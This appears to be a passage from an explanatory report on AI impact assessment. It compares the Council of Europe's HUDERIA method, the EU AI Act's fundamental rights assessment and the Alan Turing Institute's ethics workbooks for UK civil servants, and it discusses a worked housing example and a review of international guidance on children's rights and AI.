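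One argument for this flexibility is that compulsory consultation on every minor system would use up people's time and could itself become a formality. HUDERIA is also more demanding than some other voluntary schemes. At the 2025 forum, Murielle Popa-Fabre, an adviser on AI policy, compared it with the G7's code of conduct. She said that under the G7 scheme companies post information on a platform for others to check, while HUDERIA brings together people who interact with a system. A simple way to judge whether such a meeting mattered is to ask the organisation what it changed as a result and why it rejected the other suggestions.

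Engagement is harder when a product is designed far from where it is used. Panellists at the July 2026 event said that AI products sold in Africa, Asia and Latin America are usually designed elsewhere, so due diligence becomes a compliance exercise completed before the product arrives. Pria Chetty, the director of Research ICT Africa, argued that a product can comply fully where it was designed and "still fail the community that receives it". The panel was not discussing HUDERIA, which covers the place of use and advises a new review when conditions change. But the importer or local operator would have to carry out that review, and may not have the necessary information about the model.

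Honest assessors can also disagree about how severe a harm is. Suppose two people assess a career-planning tool that sometimes recommends jobs below a user's ability. One might imagine a confident graduate who ignores the advice and call the harm minor, while the other imagines a disabled school-leaver who gives up on university and calls it severe. The Ukrainian participants asked for examples by group because of cases like this. In the 2024 pilot, two states worked on the same invented case, which could have shown how much assessors disagree, but the Council of Europe did not report whether they reached the same conclusions.

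The Council argues in its defence that a single formula would not suit every country and type of system. A fixed scale can still make assessments easier to compare, even if assessors disagree about which level applies. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reported on a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers, who rate likelihood and severity on a four-level scale for each right separately. The method uses no numeric scores and does not average across rights, so mild effects on some rights cannot obscure a grave effect on another. It appears to be the method that Mantelero (2026) prepared as ethics advice in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, which carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance.

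### Overlap with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, how it could harm those people, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires them to notify a regulator of the results. The duty begins on 2 December 2027, according to Rijo.

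An organisation that did both assessments separately would repeat a lot of work, as both involve identifying affected people, possible harms and remedies. But HUDERIA also covers the development of a system and its effects on democracy and the rule of law, and any organisation can use it. The Act treats the fictional retail chain's recruitment tool as high-risk, for example, but does not require an ordinary private retailer to carry out the fundamental rights assessment. The chain could use HUDERIA to do one voluntarily.

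The Council wants HUDERIA to be compatible with the EU assessment and plans a report on how it fits with other frameworks, due by 31 December 2027, four weeks after the EU duty begins. Organisations may therefore have to work out the overlap themselves, although the Ukrainian companies asked for help with this. Another option is the free software from the Catalan data protection authority that Rijo (2026) described in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. It rates four risk indicators for each right affected. An organisation facing a legal deadline may prefer a tool made for that purpose, so HUDERIA may be more useful outside the EU and in cases the Act's duty does not cover.

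### What the Council has yet to finish

The CAI kept open the possibility of adding the missing Resource D to the COBRA materials later, but the new committee's work plan does not list it as a separate item.

Two other parts are due by the end of 2026. In April, members of the CDNET examined draft guidance on stakeholder engagement. They asked for more attention to people a system affects indirectly, and for organisations to use feedback at every stage. The committee sent the draft back for revision and decided to examine the new version in writing.

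The section on roles and responsibilities was at an earlier stage, with only a discussion paper to consider. The committee aimed to adopt it at its next full meeting, on 21 to 23 October 2026. The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* page lists that meeting but not its results, so it is unclear whether the section was adopted. The section matters because AI projects often involve several organisations. If a supplier trains a model and a hospital uses it, each may assume that the other has checked for discrimination.

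Procurement guidelines, the report on compatibility with other frameworks, and documentation templates are all due by the end of 2027, but the committee has postponed work on the templates until the other parts are further along. The online tool has also been slow to arrive. The Turing showed the CAI a possible web interface in November 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024), and in April 2026 the CDNET was still discussing a "potential" tool. None of the planned parts is specifically about judging severity, although the templates could include the worked examples that the Ukrainian companies wanted.

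## The Turing workbooks and the report on children's rights

Jayadeva's contribution to HUDERIA is hard to trace, but she is a named author of workbooks in which the Turing teaches British civil servants a similar kind of assessment. The Turing has also published a report on AI and children's rights, but she did not write it.

### What the workbooks are for

The workbooks update the Alan Turing Institute's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), the UK government's official guidance on the subject for public bodies. In 2021 the National AI Strategy recommended expanding that guidance, and the institute did so over the next two years with money from the government's Office for AI and a research council.

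*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* is a series of eight workbooks. The first is an introduction, two deal with sustainability, and the rest cover fairness, data stewardship, safety, explainability and accountability. Most take their examples from a single public service, such as healthcare or policing. The series is mainly for civil servants, but anyone can use it for free. Some civil servants act as "AI Ethics Champions" and run workshops for their colleagues, using an edition with notes for facilitators.

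Jayadeva is an author of at least four of the eight workbooks in the series by Leslie and colleagues: the introduction, both parts on sustainability, and the one on fairness. The series website doesn't name the workbooks' authors. The introduction has 11 authors, and the other three have 13 each. She is listed fifth on all four, and the lists don't show who wrote what.

### The Process-Based Governance Framework

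The workbooks teach the Process-Based Governance Framework, a way to document who does what, and when, to keep a public-sector AI project ethical. It is based on four values, which the Turing calls the SUM Values because they are meant to support, underwrite and motivate responsible work. In *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One*, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) drew these values from human rights and from bioethics, the study of ethical problems in medicine and the life sciences. They chose each value in response to a known hazard of AI and illustrate all four with a system that analyses patients' speech to help psychiatrists.

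| Value | Hazard | What could go wrong in psychiatry |
|---|---|---|
| Respect the dignity of individuals | Loss of autonomy | A patient is uncomfortable with the automatic analysis. |
| Connect with each other openly and sincerely | Loss of human contact and empathy | The system damages the relationship between patient and doctor. |
| Care for everyone's wellbeing | Poor or dangerous results | Bad training data leads to errors that harm the patient. |
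| Protect justice and the public interest | Bias and discrimination | The training data comes from an unrepresentative group, so the system treats other groups unfairly. |

These values are too general to guide an engineer's daily work, so the framework adds six principles, which the later workbooks cover, and attaches tasks to each. For fairness, a team assesses its project for bias and explains in plain language which definition of fairness it has chosen. For data stewardship, it keeps a factsheet on the origin and quality of its data.

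The team enters these tasks in a log, with the people responsible, the dates for follow-up and the rules for keeping records. A hospital testing the speech system might name the analyst who will compare its error rates across ethnic groups and set a date for repeating the comparison. If nobody does the comparison, the hospital can check the log to see who was responsible. An auditor would still have to look at the work itself, because a team can log a test that was done carelessly.

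### Deciding whom to involve

In these workbooks, sustainability means attention to a system's effects on people over time. It involves two tasks, stakeholder engagement and then the Stakeholder Impact Assessment. In stakeholder engagement, the team describes the system, lists the people it may affect and considers which of the four values it may harm. Members then reflect on how their own background and position may limit what they notice.

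Next, the team decides how much say to give the people affected. It can inform them of its decisions, consult them on topics it has already chosen, share decisions with them as partners, or empower them to make decisions themselves. Leslie and colleagues advise more involvement where the risks are greater or where the team has little in common with the groups most affected. For a city planning bus routes with AI, they suggest focus groups as a form of partnership. To empower residents, the city could set up a citizens' jury, in which 12 to 24 people deliberate for two to seven days.

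They also warn that engagement can be used to legitimise a project without real participation. To prevent this, they have the team state its objective in advance and record the reasons if money or time forces a compromise. The team puts all of this in a Project Summary Report, which it updates after each impact assessment.

### The Stakeholder Impact Assessment

In *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two*, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) explain that a team carries out the assessment while designing the system, again after training and testing the model, and then repeatedly once the system is in use. Each time, the team records the date, the members involved, any outsiders it consulted and its answers to the questions. After the design stage, it also sets dates for public consultation and the next assessment.

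Most of the questions belong to the design stage. The team first asks whether AI is the right solution, given existing methods, users' needs, the data and the available resources. It then asks whether the target variable, which is the outcome the model will predict, fairly represents the project's aim. Questions about individuals cover autonomy, health, privacy and freedom of expression. Questions about society include equal treatment, social cohesion, fair trials and future generations. The team also adds its own questions about its sector.

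The assessment template appears to contain an editing error. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three forms of discrimination: harassment, direct discrimination (treating people worse because of a characteristic such as race) and indirect discrimination (applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage). The template has a question on harassment and one on adverse treatment, but then repeats the harassment question word for word where a reader would expect one on indirect discrimination. A broader question about discriminatory harm partly fills the gap. But indirect discrimination is a common problem in models that learn from past decisions, so teams would do well to add the missing question.

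### A worked example: finding land for housing

Leslie and colleagues illustrate the assessment with an invented borough that plans to build 10,000 homes in ten years, half of them affordable. Its planners consider only land that developers, owners and estate agents put forward, and they take up to ten months to allocate sites. The council proposes a model that would classify every site in the borough as suitable or unsuitable for housing. Planners would review the suitable sites and hold a public consultation on them. Developers could then build without neighbours being consulted again, and an application would count as approved if the council did not respond within two weeks.

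The model would learn from 1,300 local sites. The council would apply the label "suitable" to the sites it had already accepted for housing and "unsuitable" to an equal number of others. The question about the target variable matters here because some of the "unsuitable" sites may be good ones that nobody proposed, in which case the model would partly learn what developers preferred. Leslie and colleagues add that if past decisions were discriminatory, a site's location could act as a proxy for residents' race or wealth.

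Workshop participants answer the questions in the roles of officials and residents. Katherine, who is 73, is waiting for a home that suits her limited mobility. George owns a restaurant and worries about his rent. Ali, who is 17, helps to run a community garden. Participants have to weigh faster housebuilding against the loss of contact between residents and the council. Those who judge by consequences may think the new homes justify the loss, while those who judge by principle may find it unacceptable however many homes the council builds. All the participants then vote on whether to develop the model.

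In the story, the council goes ahead but restores the consultation of neighbours, drops the advance approval and first introduces the model in one small area. During development, the team finds that the model selects too few sites because it favours land with little green or public space, so the team removes that variable. It also adds commercial buildings after a change in planning policy. The model performs acceptably in tests, but in the second assessment the team records both changes and recognises a new risk to local businesses, which it decides to monitor.

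After the launch, a developer applies to build over Ali's garden, and landlords refuse to renew the leases of businesses like George's. Katherine gets an accessible home, but the only leisure centre nearby has closed and the model's data is out of date. The team can update the model or withdraw it. If the team updates the data and restores the green-space variable, building stays on target but shops keep losing their premises. If the team withdraws the model, residents can debate what "affordable" should mean, but building slows to its earlier rate and the council may miss its target.

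The example is a good argument for repeating an assessment, since nobody at the design stage could have predicted the change in planning policy. It also shows a weakness in the team's approach, which had no rule for when a risk should stop a project, so the team launched despite knowing about the risk to businesses.

### Comparison with HUDERIA

The workbooks resemble HUDERIA partly because all six people who wrote the 2021 proposal for HUDERIA also worked on them. Under both methods, a team considers whether to build the system at all, identifies the people the system may affect, reflects on its own blind spots and revisits the assessment later.

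HUDERIA assesses AI systems against human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whereas the Stakeholder Impact Assessment also covers wellbeing, human relationships and the environment. Civil servants can therefore use the Stakeholder Impact Assessment to consider harms that violate no one's rights, such as residents losing touch with the council. However, they may treat a right as one more value to trade against the benefits. Human rights law allows limits on many rights, but only for particular reasons and in proportion, and it allows no exceptions to a few, such as freedom from torture.

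HUDERIA users also estimate the severity and probability of each harm. The workbook template has space for written answers but no ratings, which makes it simpler to complete but harder to use for comparing projects or deciding which harm to tackle first.

HUDERIA is for governments and companies in many countries, while the Turing wrote the workbooks mainly for the British public sector. Both are voluntary. Leslie and colleagues tell teams to use their assessment alongside the data protection assessment that the law requires for high-risk uses of personal data and the equality assessment that helps public authorities meet their equality duties.

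Three public bodies helped to test the workbooks and reviewed their content: the Ministry of Justice for both parts on sustainability, the Information Commissioner's Office for fairness, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission for the introduction. Their involvement shows official interest while the Turing was developing the material, but testing a workshop is different from using the assessment on a live system. The case studies do not refer to specific projects, so they are not evidence of adoption either. Completed assessments from named public projects would be much better evidence.

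### Children in the workbooks

The sustainability workbooks discuss children in most detail when they cover models that predict which children are at risk of abuse or neglect. These models may give a family a higher risk score if a parent was in foster care as a child or the child has had contact with social services before. Leslie and colleagues point out that these facts predict harm only if past care was ineffective. Suppose a council improves its foster care, and people who grew up in it become more capable parents. A model trained on older records would still rate them as a danger, and social workers might investigate families who need no intervention.

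Changes in the law or in the threshold for receiving help can also make a model's scores misleading. Leslie and colleagues advise councils to monitor these models continually and reassess them whenever policy or practice changes. A council may also have to explain a score to the family. The explainability workbook uses examples from social care. According to the Alan Turing Institute, it covers the main types of explanation and practical tasks for providing them.

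This advice is useful for one kind of system, but it is not a general method for protecting children's rights. The assessment template has no separate question about children, although teams must consider age along with other protected characteristics. Ali is under 18 and therefore legally a child under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, yet workshop participants consider him simply as a resident.

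### The 2023 report on children's rights

*AI, Children's Rights, & Wellbeing* (2023), by Jayadeva's Turing colleagues Sabeehah Mahomed, Mhairi Aitken, Ayça Atabey, Janis Wong and Morgan Briggs, compares international guidance on the subject. Jayadeva is not an author, and the acknowledgements do not mention her. Aitken, Briggs and Wong wrote workbooks with her, Mahomed reviewed two of them, and the report's bibliography includes *Data Justice Stories*, which Jayadeva co-wrote. Her own remarks on children are in the interview for young readers.

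The report followed a 2021 study in which UK public sector staff told the Turing they lacked clear guidance on children and AI. Mahomed and colleagues reviewed more than 30 frameworks, a term they used for anything from policy guidelines to research reports. They selected 13 for close analysis, all in English and published by international organisations between January 2018 and June 2023. UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, produced five, and the others came from bodies such as the African Union, the Council of Europe and the OECD.

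The researchers marked the passages in each document that dealt with children's rights, children's wellbeing, or policies centred on children. They used software to calculate the percentage of the document each topic took up and displayed the results in heatmaps (colour-coded grids). A second heatmap covered four groups of rights in the UN Convention: non-discrimination, the child's best interests, the child's views and protection from exploitation. Several people marked the passages, and they reached 86% agreement after discussing their differences and repeating the exercise.

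All 13 frameworks mentioned children's rights, but the topic took up more than 50% of the document in fewer than half of them. There was wide agreement on protecting children from exploitation, including companies' use of their data for profit. Most concentrated more on risks than benefits, although children are generally enthusiastic about technology. Governments featured mainly as protectors of children. Few frameworks dealt with governments' own violations, though the African Union's paper warned states against unethical surveillance and internet shutdowns.

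Mahomed and colleagues also found that frameworks on children's agency tended to emphasise giving children suitable information. They argued that this is not enough and that children should take part in decisions throughout the design of policies and services that affect them. Recommendations for private companies less often included direct involvement and were usually just to consider children's perspectives.

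The percentages measure how much text each document gives a topic, not how strong its commitments are. A one-page legal duty in a 50-page document would score 2%, while a long discussion with no firm commitment could score much higher. The researchers acknowledge that their totals included blank space, references and appendices. They also note that most of the organisations were based in Europe and North America, that a few organisations supplied many of the documents, and that they excluded national frameworks. Two of the 13, from the Council of Europe and the African Union, did not mention AI specifically. The report is a useful guide to what international bodies were discussing by mid-2023, but it cannot show which framework protects children best.

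### Child rights impact assessment

A child rights impact assessment uses the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as its standard. In the housing example, the assessment team would consider how losing the garden affected young people's right to play, whether the plan was in their best interests, and whether the council had listened to them. Since most residents could gain from the new homes, a team that treated Ali as just one of the residents might reach a different view.

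Mahomed and colleagues found that six of the 13 frameworks mentioned this kind of assessment. That count includes any mention, so it overstates how many organisations wanted to require one. The UN's 2021 guidance on children's rights in the digital environment went furthest of the examples they describe, recommending that states make the assessments compulsory and publish the results. In its paper on children's data, UNICEF also recognised the value of doing a child rights assessment alongside a data protection assessment, which would save a team from collecting the same facts twice.

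The Council of Europe planned a child rights assessment tool to complement HUDERIA, but the HUDERIA texts it published in April 2026 do not include one. Apart from the entries on children in COBRA, those texts contain no separate procedure for teams to work through the rights in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.
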